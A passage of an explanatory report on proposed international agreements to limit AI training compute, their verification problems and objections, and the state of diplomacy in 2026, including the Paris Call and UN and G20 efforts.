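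The limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since nobody could recall the ones that anyone can download. To stop developers from improving them much further, the draft also prohibits using more than 10²³ operations for additional training of existing models.

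Owners would have to declare clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep them in monitored facilities. A technical body would follow developments and adjust the thresholds. Members would withhold chips from non-members, and as a last resort they could sabotage, seize or destroy hardware that any country, member or not, was using to build superintelligence. Of the three designs, only this one includes a direct way to stop a non-member determined to build it. Using force could also lead to war, particularly if the evidence is ambiguous or the non-member has nuclear weapons.

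The draft's restriction on research into better algorithms is its most fragile part. If algorithms continue to improve threefold a year, the technical body would have to lower the compute limit to about 10²² operations within about four years to hold AI ability at the same level, and four H100s can do that much in four weeks. The compute limit therefore won't work for long unless the research restriction does too. That restriction would be hard to verify, because satellites can't detect a few mathematicians working at a whiteboard, and it would require governments to restrict ideas that have many harmless uses. However, new ideas usually need testing on a lot of chips, so monitoring the chips would also slow research.

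The draft also assumes that the American and Chinese governments both want to stop, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They have written down what a ban would require if governments decided they needed one, which is useful in a crisis, when there may be little time to draft anything.

### Objections to any agreement

Many people doubt that the United States and China could agree on this while each is trying to get ahead. American officials present chip controls as a way to protect a lead, and if China accepted safeguards in return for chips, it would have to trust those same officials to keep supplying them. The usual reply is that rivals have made such agreements before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles, and each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to count them. This precedent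 suggests that rivals can have reason to agree, but verification would be harder for AI, because a satellite can count missile silos far more reliably than it can identify a training run. Much depends on whether both governments come to see losing control of AI as a danger to themselves, rather than as an argument the other side uses to slow them down.

Another objection is that an agreement would concentrate power. A handful of countries would decide who may train advanced models, and the few companies with approval would be protected from new competitors. Supporters answer that control of chips and models is already concentrated, and that an agreement could at least impose duties on those who hold it. This is only a partial answer, since a treaty could make a temporary advantage permanent. Under the NPT, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament,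 and more than half a century later all five still have them. A fairer AI agreement would need to give other countries something definite, such as guaranteed access to models and a vote on the thresholds.

Inspection also raises concerns about national sovereignty. Large data centres hold business secrets and sometimes military work, and a government may reasonably refuse to let a rival's nationals inside. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Senate required that samples taken by inspectors stay in the country, and Congress later let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The convention survived these conditions, but other governments could cite them to claim the same privileges. Trager's design avoids most of this problem because foreign inspectors would audit regulators rather than computers, though they would learn less as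 a result.

Falling compute requirements weaken all three designs. Supporters can reply that dangerous abilities would appear first in the largest training runs, so a threshold that works for only a few years still gives governments time to prepare defences before smaller developers catch up. That seems right for risks that defenders can prepare for, such as attacks on software they can repair in advance, but it is less reassuring for a model that nobody could control.

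### Where diplomacy stands

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations also signed. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese company. Of the countries that could withhold chips or the machines to make them, only the Netherlands signed. The declaration remains open to others.

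The AI companies that signed the Paris Call agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results. They acknowledged that these models "transcend national borders in their development", but promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. A company could therefore keep its promise and still face very different rules in two countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

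Britain, which was not among the first signatories, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, along with South Korea and Japan, so its membership is closer to what an agreement on training would need. However, it works by consensus, and its decisions are not legally binding.

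The UN Security Council discussed AI on September 23, 2026. Two months later, Al Jazeera reported, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A year is very short for a treaty, since the UN took more than three years to agree on a declaration on human cloning that was not even binding. Guterres would also have to overcome American resistance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

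The United States and China have discussed AI risks directly on a small scale, but no public agreement between them limits AI training or provides for inspecting it. Their officials held the first formal talks in Geneva in May 2024 and reached no agreement. That November, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful, but it did not require either government to give anything up or let the other check its compliance. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai.

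Pressure for an international agreement has grown inside the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. A bill responding to the statement would have a federal agency track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. This would give American officials better evidence about the danger to use in any negotiation, and they could start collecting it before another country agreed to anything.
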